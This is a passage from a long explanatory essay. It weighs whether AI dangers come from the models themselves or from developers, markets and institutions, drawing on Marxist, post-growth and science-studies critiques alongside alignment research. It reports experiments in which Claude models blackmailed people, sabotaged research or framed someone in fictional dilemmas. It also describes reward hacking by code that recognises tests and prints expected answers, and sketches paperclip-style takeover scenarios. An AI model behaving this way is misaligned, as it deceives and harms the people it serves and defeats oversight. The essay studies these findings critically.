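The last row is strong evidence that training text affects how a model behaves, since the documents made up only about 1% of the training data and the improvement carried over to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that bad examples make a model behave badly is much weaker. A model choosing at random between two actions would score 50%, so adding stories of bad AIs moved the result from slightly better than chance to chance, and it had no effect on the other scenarios.

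Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by nearly a third in one set of scenarios and by almost half in the other, even though it left the record of human bargaining and coercion almost untouched. Some of the bad behaviour therefore seems to come from what people have written about machines, rather than from how people treat one another, which is the source Sornette and colleagues propose. Vallor's version is consistent with this finding, because she counts people's "imaginings" among the things a model reflects.

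Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model that had read extra stories of bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, whereas it would have behaved worse if models simply copied what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

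The closest thing to a test on a commercial system comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. They considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged it, whether another part of training had, or whether safety training had left a gap, and concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model acting on its own in a dramatic plot fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

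They then trained versions of Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios that tempted it to. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%. The most efficient material, which did not resemble the test at all, showed the model advising a user who faced a dilemma. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts, which had cut the rate to about 1%.

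Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs. These reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a further run, the benefit of the documents about the constitution lasted through later training by reward.

These results support the prediction that new text changes conduct, but they fit less well with the idea of a mindless reflection. The first two sets of transcripts both showed refusals, yet the set that included reasons worked far better. Training on advice to other people also changed the model's own behaviour. The model therefore learned something more general than the behaviour it was shown.

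It is uncertain how widely the effects of such training generalise. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on test-like scenarios improved the test score without improving results on separate audits. Seven months later Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, judged that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if the best methods from May generalise further than most, but not to every context. Poor generalisation doesn't refute the mirror argument, since a small amount of added text might have less influence than the much larger body of text the model first learned from, but it does make the remedy less dependable.

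### Behaviour learned from reward

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt at a task. The late-braking car learned its behaviour this way, without any text or human driver's example to learn from.

A language model starts from the human record, but the score it gets in training can soon matter more. Suppose a model cheats on one programming task in a thousand, by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Cheating always passes, while honest attempts pass 40% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach in proportion to its average score, the odds of cheating start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5, every round. After eight rounds they have grown about 1,500-fold, and the model cheats on roughly 60% of tasks. Real training is messier, but even there, how often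 people cheat no longer explains how often the model does.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, describes how a shortcut learned on one task can grow into a general tendency to pursue whatever the grader can be made to reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their documents and stories to stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training tasks encourage it, so developers would also have to fix the rewards.

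A defender of Vallor can answer that people also write the scoring rules, so a careless score still reflects its makers. That is true and supports the causal claim, but it is a different argument from the one about mirrors. It places the cause in a particular developer's choice of score and in whatever training found to satisfy that score, and a wiser or kinder human record would not remove either.

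### Does relying on AI weaken judgement?

Controlled studies of learning partly support the last step of Vallor's argument, which is about people. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without help, than those who had practised with no AI.

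Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the assisted group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the AI write the code, but this comparison was not randomised, and those who asked may have been more curious to begin with.

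Both experiments measured whether people learned a new skill over a short period, whereas Vallor fears that, over years, people will lose a capacity they already have. Unlike problems in mathematics and programming, moral questions often have no answer that everyone accepts, so a researcher would have to define good judgement before measuring its decline.

In the Turkish experiment, the hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had worked without AI. Both versions ran on the same model, but the researchers had set them up differently, so the loss of skill was not an unavoidable result of using AI.

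## What do Marxist critics say, and do they agree on who is in control?

Marxist critics, like the humanists, think people blame machines for what people do. They look for the cause in ownership rather than in lost habits of judgement, but they disagree about how much the owners control. Some think a small group of powerful people steers AI development, while others think even the owners have almost no choice. Each side can find support in Karl Marx's account of the nineteenth-century factory.

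### Marx on machines and their owners

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx recounts two centuries of attacks on machines. Ribbon-weavers rioted in Leiden, and in 1758 people who had lost their work set fire to the first water-powered wool-shearing machine. In the early nineteenth century the Luddites destroyed machinery across the English manufacturing districts, mainly because of the power-loom. Marx thought these workers had the wrong target, and wrote that it took time and experience before workers learned to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital".

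Capital, in this sense, is anything an owner uses to make more money. A loom that does a day's weaving in half a day could let the weaver go home at noon. But a factory owner who has paid for the loom loses money whenever it stands idle. A rival's better loom may also make it worthless before it wears out, so he keeps it running as long as he can. This is why Marx could write that machinery shortens working hours when "considered alone" but lengthens them in the service of capital.

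Marx complained that economists drew the wrong lesson from this distinction. Since the harm did not come from machines as such, they dismissed it as a mere appearance and accused anyone who objected to it of opposing machinery itself. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, whom he imagined blaming the knife for a cut throat and asking the jury whether they meant to abolish a tool so useful in surgery. A developer that blamed its model for a death would be making a similar argument. The comparison fails in one respect, because the person holding a knife controls what it does, while a trained system may do something its developer neither chose nor foresaw.

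Marx's book supports two answers to whether the owners chose the harm. One is that they did. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, knowingly replaced workers with machines and was pleased with the result. He told an official commission that, after the engineers' strikes of 1851, he had brought in self-acting tools, cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits. Marx added that one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts.

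In the preface, however, Marx wrote that he treated people only as "personifications of economic categories". He said that his standpoint, less than any other, could "make the individual responsible" for relations that had formed that person. An owner who kept his hand-loom weavers on out of kindness would have had to charge more for cloth than his competitors, and would soon have been unable to employ the weavers at all.

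### The case that a minority is in control

A Marxian critique of the alignment problem, published in *AI and Ethics* in 2024, develops the first answer. It responds to the March 2023 pause letter and names three misconceptions.

One misconception is that AI acts for itself. People credited the machines of the Industrial Revolution with a will, and did the same with home computers in the 1980s, because imagining a will is easier than learning how a machine works. Marx himself sometimes wrote of the factory as a monster. Another misconception is that AI is out of control. New technology changes people's lives quickly and unexpectedly, so they feel that nobody controls it, when somebody else does. The last is that the problem is technical or philosophical, to be solved with better algorithms or ethical principles. If a minority already controls AI, the problem is political, and the solution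 is to give other people a say.

The evidence comes from cases in which someone is clearly in control. China, the United States, Germany and France have national AI strategies, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is planning Neom, a region of new cities where algorithms and robots would run the services. According to the critique, he is rushing the project to secure his position before his opponents can react.

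These cases show that people control whether, where and how fast others build AI. The technical threat model is about whether anyone can predict and correct what a trained system will do, which is a different kind of control. The crown prince can order a city that runs on software without knowing what the software has learned. By the critique's own account, even the scientists who build large language models do not fully understand them, so its further conclusion that humans already have control over AI is hard to accept.

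The view has a practical strength. In 2022, residents of San Francisco protested against weaponised police robots and stopped the city from deploying them. If all AI development were controlled by identifiable bodies that changed course when people objected, it would be fairly clear what to do. But the city was not racing anyone to deploy the robots, and it lost little by backing down.

### The case that nobody is

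Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, give the second answer. They begin with climate change, where humanity has become able to alter the whole planet but somehow cannot stop doing so. They compare this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings brooms to life to carry water and cannot make them stop. Unlike the brooms, oil wells work only because people operate them, but executives and boards decide how much the operators pump. The executives aren't free either, because one who earns less than the expected profit loses the job, and a company that falls behind loses its market and may go bankrupt.

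So Blix and Glimmer call the will that drives the wells "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's". It looks like the will of the board members, but anyone else in their seats would have to act the same way. Blix and Glimmer borrow the cultural critic Mark Fisher's idea that people find this unthinkable. Even when we know better, we keep assuming that someone is in charge and could do otherwise.

They use this to explain why people fear AI. A chatbot produces text with no author behind it, and readers can't help imagining one, as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued. People therefore face a will that belongs to no one and text that no one meant, and they imagine the same being behind both. The only machines people have known with something like a will of their own are machines that have to earn a profit, so they imagine a superintelligent AI with the same endless appetite.

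Blix and Glimmer's main example is the paperclip story, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent AI the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom uses the story to argue that an aim that is harmless on a small scale can be lethal when a very capable system pursues it without limit. Blix and Glimmer read it as a disguised description of capital. They see a factory that must always produce more, whatever it destroys, as an ordinary fact of economic life, and they think blaming the machine's intelligence hides this.

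They call this reading "a suspicion", which is about as much as the argument can support. It may well explain why the story caught on, but a story can catch on for bad reasons and still describe a real danger. Whether a trained system could pursue a badly chosen aim too far depends on how training works and how capable the system is, and we can't learn that from the history of capitalism. Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review from the left, complains that the book relies so heavily on familiar academic ideas that it rules out a broader critical discussion of AI.

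### Why the disagreement matters

Suppose the board of a leading AI company wants to spend an extra year testing its next system. If a powerful minority is in control, the board can do so, and the public should ask why it hasn't. If Blix and Glimmer are right, shareholders will replace the board or customers will go to a rival, and a similar system will come out on schedule. On the first view, the remedy is to take decisions away from identifiable people. Blix and Glimmer's view implies that the posts themselves have to change, because new people in them would soon behave like the old ones.

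Each view could be right about some firms, but they cannot both be right about the same firm at the same time. An owner's freedom depends partly on how strong the competition is, because a firm far ahead of its rivals can survive a delay that would ruin a firm level with its rivals.

The second view also resembles the technical threat model it criticises. Profit is a proxy for what people want from a firm, much as a training score is a proxy for what developers want from a system. Growing and avoiding bankruptcy help a firm earn profits whether it sells oil or office supplies, so firms with different products behave alike, just as instrumental convergence predicts for AI systems with different goals. The process is also hard to correct from inside, because anyone who tries loses the position that allowed them to try.

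Blix and Glimmer don't suggest that capital is conscious. If something without a mind can work towards an end that its participants don't share, and defeat their attempts to stop it, then an AI system's lack of a mind is no reason to think it couldn't do the same. This is a problem for the *AI and Ethics* critique, which argues that AI cannot get out of control because it has no will.

One large difference between the two processes is that capital still works through people, who can refuse. A general strike would stop the oil wells in a day. According to the publisher's description on Firestorm's page, *Why We Fear AI* (2025) aims to provide the basis for a class-based politics of technology. It suggests that workers who fear an AI uprising may really fear their own tools returning as an alien power, while for the ruling class the same story may express a fear of revolution.

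Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes". A company that replaced its staff with AI would depend much less on workers who might strike, and an AI system that could maintain its own servers would not depend on them. A Marxist therefore has a separate reason to take very capable AI seriously as a technology, because it could remove the means workers have used to resist capital.

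### Are corporations already runaway machines?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang did much to popularise the comparison between firms and runaway AI. His BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and improves itself until it covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such a machine could outwit humanity yet never consider whether its plan was a good one. Then he realised that machines without this kind of insight already exist, and that "we just call them corporations" (quoted on kottke.org in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between "civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies"*). He concluded that technology executives had imagined a monster that behaves like their own companies.

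The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within weeks in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that firms and superintelligent machines would have much in common, since both pursue a narrow goal and ignore most of what people value, but he denied that this made the machines any less likely. He pointed out that fusion power stations would resemble stars, and nobody takes that as evidence that fusion power will never exist. He added that the worry about AI began with Bostrom at Oxford and with Yudkowsky, and that technology executives adopted it later, so the executives' psychology could not explain where it came from.

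Alexander also answered the puzzle about insight. The people who make up Facebook know that others enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A system can understand what people want without tending to provide it, so Chiang's own comparison makes the strawberry machine more plausible.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as a way to look at it. That is a fair reading of much of the essay. But one of them thought Chiang was also making a direct argument about AI, that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that people could imagine it "taking almost any form with equal justification", including a mathematician that only proves theorems. Another reader replied that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, there is little reason to expect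 most of them to be safe.

The most detailed reply to the comparison itself is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It grants that a company can do some things no individual could, such as design an airliner as good as Boeing's, but only when people can divide up the task. If Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have hired a very strong player, but its other employees would hardly have helped. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of thousands on the internet.

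Adding people helps a company less and less. Suppose each person suggests one strategy, the quality of the suggestions follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the company always recognises the best. The best suggestion will average about 123 with ten people, 138 with a hundred, and 149 with a thousand. Real companies do worse, since colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers do not always pick the right one. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, likewise calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense.

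Firms also think and act no faster than the people in them, which gives governments time to respond. Those people have interests of their own. Arbital notes that an executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, and that even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Every company also has to deal with other firms, governments and the public, which are at least as clever as it is. A superintelligent machine might be faster than all of them, make copies of itself that don't disagree with one another, and have nobody inside it who could refuse.

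All of this makes the machine more dangerous than the firm, so it gives Marxists no reason to think better of firms. Tobacco companies sold cigarettes for decades after doctors knew they were harmful, even though humans ran the companies and governments could regulate them. If a process made of people is that hard to stop, one without people would be harder. The reply also depends on firms keeping humans in charge. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that boards, which already delegate a great deal, will hand more power to computers as the computers get better at running companies. Critch and Russell's production web begins the same way.

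### Critics of the economy who are not Marxists

Other writers blame the economy without adopting Marx's theory. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop treating economic growth as a goal. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that AI that serves human wellbeing is unlikely to come from an economy at odds with it. They think developing very capable AI in such an economy would amount to training the AI to pursue endless growth.

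That last step is weak if they mean it literally, because none of the scores developers use in training measures economic growth. Economic pressure affects which tasks developers choose and how much time they spend on testing, which is a more believable way for it to influence the finished system.

O'Neill and colleagues propose *satisficing* as a remedy, which means aiming for enough of several things rather than as much as possible of one. They would guide AI by the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with a minimum for each human need and a maximum for each kind of environmental damage. They find it harder to imagine a paperclip disaster from a system told to keep humanity between those limits than from one told to maximise economic output.

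Harm from a system with a limited goal may be harder to imagine, but it is still possible. A system that had to make exactly a million paperclips could take over more and more computers to recount them, since there would always be a small chance that it had miscounted. A system that had to meet a minimum standard of health could alter the hospital records. Setting several limits at once would prevent some of this behavior, but a cooperative, like a corporation, would still have to write the limits down and check that the system had learned what they meant.

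O'Neill and colleagues place the risk in machines as well as in developers and institutions. They write that AI presents an existential risk that could be greater than climate change, and they want developers to favour tools that people operate over autonomous systems. They would also turn the main AI companies into non-profit bodies under collective ownership, or move the research to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the joint European particle physics laboratory. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that the rich will use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Hinton is also one of the best-known people to warn that AI could take control from humans, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two worries.

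The security expert Bruce Schneier separates the two kinds of problem more sharply in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). When AI systems mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks, he counts the problem as technological. He treats who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity and whether it takes publishers' work without payment as questions of incentives. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. This is Marx's distinction between a machine and its use, although Schneier draws on Chiang, who said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism".

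One of Schneier's own examples fits both sides of his distinction. He lists AI models' habit of flattering users and answering confidently without evidence as a technological problem, then explains that developers choose to train models that please people. An incentive has produced a learned behaviour that stays with the model, so a new owner with better motives would inherit it and have to train it away.

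He uses the distinction to argue for a strong version of the priority claim. He does not want to slow AI down, and he thinks proposals to pause AI research or have the government screen the most advanced models ignore the social problems behind the technology. Instead, he would make companies pay for their environmental damage, tax their profits, enforce antitrust law and require directors to serve more than just majority shareholders. These reforms would address the doctor's case well, but none would reveal whether a model had learned something its developers did not intend, which screening tests at least try to do. Breaking up large companies could also add competitors to the race that O'Neill and colleagues want to reduce.

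### State-led and public AI

If the pursuit of profit makes AI dangerous, developers that do not depend on profit should do better. China looks like a natural test, and Schneier presents it as a different political and economic system. Its developers produce smaller, cheaper models and give them away, while the leading American companies keep spending enormous sums on larger ones. This supports his view that the technology does not force developers to build the largest models they can.

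The Chinese example is weaker evidence about capitalism. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, which is a reason to use them sparingly under any economic system. The developers are also companies. The *AI and Ethics* critique describes China's technology firms as having to innovate to survive in a ruthless market, within a strategy set by the state. Schneier says the Chinese government also hopes that open models will spread its influence abroad. Chinese AI development is driven by national power as well as profit, so it is not evidence of what happens without the profit motive.

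Two of the critique's other examples fit Blix and Glimmer's argument less well. Joseph Stalin forced machinery onto Soviet farms in the early 1930s, in an economy without shareholders. Mohammed bin Salman is hurrying Neom for the sake of his own power, and no competitor will put him out of business if he slows down. A Marxist could reply that rivalry between states forces rulers to hurry, as markets force executives. That is plausible, but the cause is then competition for power, which abolishing private ownership would not end.

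A clearer case is Apertus, an AI model that Switzerland's public funding agencies, universities and supercomputing centres produced together. Schneier reports that they trained it on data they had checked was licensed for training, using existing public computers and renewable hydropower. Its developers had no shareholders, so Apertus shows that people can build a language model without the profit motive and without several of the harms that critics blame on that motive, such as the use of other people's work without permission.

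It doesn't show that public ownership prevents misalignment. The late-braking car would brake just as late if a city transport authority had trained it with the same score on the same empty track. With no investors to impress, the authority might have tested the car for longer or picked a better score, which would be a real gain from public ownership. Apertus provides only a little evidence of how large that gain would be, because it is not among the most capable systems, which are the most dangerous under the technical threat model.

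## What do scholars of science, technology and society say?

Marxist critics trace AI's dangers to ownership. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make technologies and whose interests those technologies serve, look more closely at the people and offices involved. Some study how ideas about AI risk gained authority with companies and governments, and others study how organisations staffed by competent people produce accidents.

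### The people behind a technology

In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner reminded readers that modernisation and industrialisation are driven by people, though he thought those people were not fully in control. He described a process called reverse adaptation, in which people change their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a school that has bought a machine to mark tests may gradually stop teaching anything the machine can't mark.

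Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) gives one example of deliberate harm and one of unplanned harm. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed expensive moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory to break the skilled moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then they had destroyed the union. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner attributed this to the mutually reinforcing interests of researchers and large farms, and found no plot against the small growers.

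Winner also read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a story about neglect, in which Victor Frankenstein is at fault less for making the creature than for running away from it. That puts responsibility on the maker, but the creature still does the killing, so the story doesn't support the claim that risk lies in developers and institutions rather than in machines.

### How ideas about AI risk gained authority

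In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues began to study the people who work on AI safety. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team started with this fund and looked at which disciplines and institutions people came from and how the community recruited them. Many had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. FTX went bankrupt that November, but the community kept growing.

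*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI safety "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Much of the community's thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live far in the future.

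*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises work by Ahmed and her colleagues, who found four sites that sustain the community. Online forums and career advisers bring people in, and the forums also record what the community thinks it knows. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus provide reasons to expect much more capable AI, and attract recruits when progress is faster than forecast. AI companies, and non-profits funded by effective altruist donors, produce research. Prize competitions, which Ahmed considered less important than the rest, draw in outsiders. In separate work on alignment researchers, she found no consensus on how to measure progress.

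Members of the community now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed thinks this is why their ideas spread so well. Frazier (2024) was less sure of this in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, noting that a United States Senate working group's roadmap for AI drew attention mainly for its focus on innovation, though it included a section on risk.

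There is good evidence that the AI safety community is close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a single funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in the article. By contrast, Ahmed has seen people on web forums advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She said this when asked whether the field discloses its funding as researchers in other industries do, in a discussion that Hendrix (2024) published as *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

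Insularity can distort research. Transformer cites a paper that compares current studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. The paper takes scheming seriously and calls for better experiments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials, so that outsiders could check claims that the community now accepts largely on trust and reputation.

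### Ideology and the pursuit of general AI

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) ask why anyone set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Timnit Gebru is the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they now criticise. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres treat as one family of overlapping ideas about using technology to create a radically better future. They trace the family's moral outlook to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that its adherents use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups.

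Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, already believed that superintelligence would be the turning point of human history when Google bought the company in 2014, hoping to make money. Torres disagrees with Blix and Glimmer, who think anyone on a company's board would have to act the same way. Both could be right about different periods, since belief may explain why people founded the companies and profit why the companies kept growing. Torres also acknowledges that many of the companies' employees reject these ideologies or have never noticed them.

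The obvious objection is that a belief's origins don't show that it is false. Karl Pearson, the statistician whom Weizenbaum criticised, was a committed eugenicist, but his correlation coefficient works equally well for people who detest eugenics. A belief's origins are also easy to get wrong. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi open the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) by tracing today's debate to 1990s science fiction, but Wiener and Samuel were already arguing about machines with unintended purposes in 1960.

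Gebru and Torres could reply that pursuing AGI is a choice of goal rather than a factual belief. If a small group with unusual hopes made that choice for everyone, the history of the choice matters to whether it was legitimate, even if every forecast the group made was correct.

The origins of a community's beliefs also affect how much weight its agreement deserves. Suppose eleven forecasters each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they all take their answer from the same book, they will always agree but be right only 70% of the time. Shared reading therefore makes the community's consensus weaker evidence than it looks, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite.

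Gebru and Torres recommend working on defined tasks for which researchers can develop safety protocols. A program that only diagnoses one disease is much easier to test than a system meant to answer any question. Many people who fear misaligned AI would accept this technical argument.

A result from technical safety research also supports the critics' demand to include more people. According to Valenzuela and Harding, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved, under certain assumptions, that a system maximising an incomplete measure of what someone wants will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off. Hadfield-Menell then applied the proof to groups. Suppose a program divides 90 hours of bus service among three districts that start with 30 hours each, and its score counts passengers in only two of them. It will raise its score by moving the third district's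 30 hours to the other two, which leaves the people it doesn't count worse off than before. The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent, so a third district whose residents worked in the other two might keep some of its service.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked whose values get into the score. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use people's preferences between two outputs as a substitute. The finding is useful, but the sample exaggerates it. They selected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited four well-known papers on training with human feedback, so papers about preferences were likely to dominate.

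They also endorse the argument that AI failures are by-products of basic design choices rather than unanticipated behaviour, and cite a critic who calls it mysticism for designers to claim ignorance of how neural networks function. But designers can know the structure of a network and every number in it without understanding how it works. A design choice can also produce behaviour that nobody anticipated.

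### The decoy argument

The broadest STS critique is *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, by Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026). Its subject is what they call the Project of AI, the network of companies, financiers and officials that is gathering money, chips, data centres and political influence. They draw on the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire and concluded that the most powerful people are those who can connect networks and set their purposes. They call a topic a decoy if it draws critics' attention away from this power and helps it grow by keeping everyone busy with AI. Decoys need not be deliberate, and well-meaning critics create some of them.

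| Decoy | What people argue about | What they overlook, according to Vertesi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | What AI really is | Money flowing to anything labelled AI |
| Inevitability | When very capable AI will arrive | Investments that help the forecast come true |
| Disruption | How many jobs AI will replace | Ordinary restructuring, and work moved offshore |
| Safety | Whether systems work safely or could end humanity | Who gains power by building them |
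| Regulatory | How to regulate AI as a product | Large firms shaping rules that hold back newcomers |

The safety decoy depends on the many meanings of "safety". Researchers commonly use "AI safety" to mean that systems are reliable, harmless and consistent with social values. Vertesi and colleagues argue that the people behind the Project of AI instead tie it to human extinction, then present their own companies as best placed to prevent it. OpenAI, for example, has written that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". The companies can keep building AI while sponsoring conferences and technical research on safety, and judging the danger falls to people who would suffer least from AI's other harms.

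Companies also use the word "safety" to address different audiences. Most of Anthropic's leaders left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting existential risk, and Vertesi and colleagues note that companies use the word to set their products apart for investors. In early 2026 Anthropic publicised its refusal to remove humans from decisions about weapons, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured the public that the Department of War would respect OpenAI's safety principles. According to this argument, these appeals to safety calm the public and create a market for "safe" products, and the network behind those products grows.

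Other scholars see more use in the ambiguity of the word "safety." Wang calls safety a boundary object, something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition, and points to a White House order that applied the word to issues ranging from civil rights to biosecurity. The ambiguity also lets critics argue that other harms should count. At the 2023 British summit on AI safety, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simpler definition that counts any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety work. That definition would leave companies less room to choose the meaning that suits them.

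Vertesi and colleagues attribute the problem to a network of actors rather than to individual chief executives. They say that an executive who needs money and legitimacy from investors is "severely constrained", because the board and the chief financial officer steer the company towards a return on investment. Founders with special voting shares have more control but still depend on financial markets. If one person is removed or one product is fixed, the rest of the network can rearrange itself. This structural explanation fits badly with their aim of holding "the right actors" to account, because responsibility that can move anywhere in a network is hard to attach to anyone.

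Their account is also hard to refute. In it, companies protect their power both when they resist regulation and when they ask for it. Safety research is treated as a decoy, and inviting affected communities to help design AI is said to feed the inevitability decoy, although Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's and Gebru's papers, recommend involving those communities more. Vertesi and colleagues call chatbots' assistance with suicide a reprehensible harm, but in their account even complaints about it serve the Project of AI.

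The authors can reply that they don't dismiss everything. They say they don't want to denigrate other work on AI and society, and they prefer some laws to others. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI as a product and often leaves companies to assess their own risks, while its Digital Markets Act restricts what dominant "gatekeeper" firms may do to others. They also suggest stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains.

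This preference implies that rules for AI products should leave the largest firms' share of money, chips and customers intact or growing, while rules for gatekeepers should reduce it. Researchers could check this over several years. But Vertesi and colleagues also say that a network can re-form out of sight whenever someone acts on one part of it, and that the largest firms may absorb even a challenger such as DeepSeek. Unless they say what such a recovery would look like, a defender of their view could explain away any result.

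Some evidence about companies' behaviour counts against the idea of a safety decoy. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If talk of danger were good publicity, the company's reviewers should have welcomed it. A defender of the idea could answer that a company profits from vague warnings about the future but not from specific findings about its own model. That answer is plausible. Whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms is a separate question that experiments can address.

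The argument also assumes that the technology is not very capable. Vertesi and colleagues write that lasting effects will come from networks of power, "not the capabilities of an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". The cyber exploits Lindsey reported are evidence against this. A powerful network may well have built the AI systems responsible, but the systems' capabilities mattered to the victims.

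### How careful organisations produce accidents

Vertesi and colleagues say that in the end safety always depends on the particulars of organisations, and they cite two sociologists who studied those particulars closely. Neither sociologist wrote about AI laboratories, but their theories imply fairly definite predictions about such laboratories.

Charles Perrow developed his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main cooling pumps stopped, someone had left valves on the backup supply closed, and a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the relief valve had shut, although it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. A misleading gauge then led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. Each failure was small, but nobody could see how they were combining.

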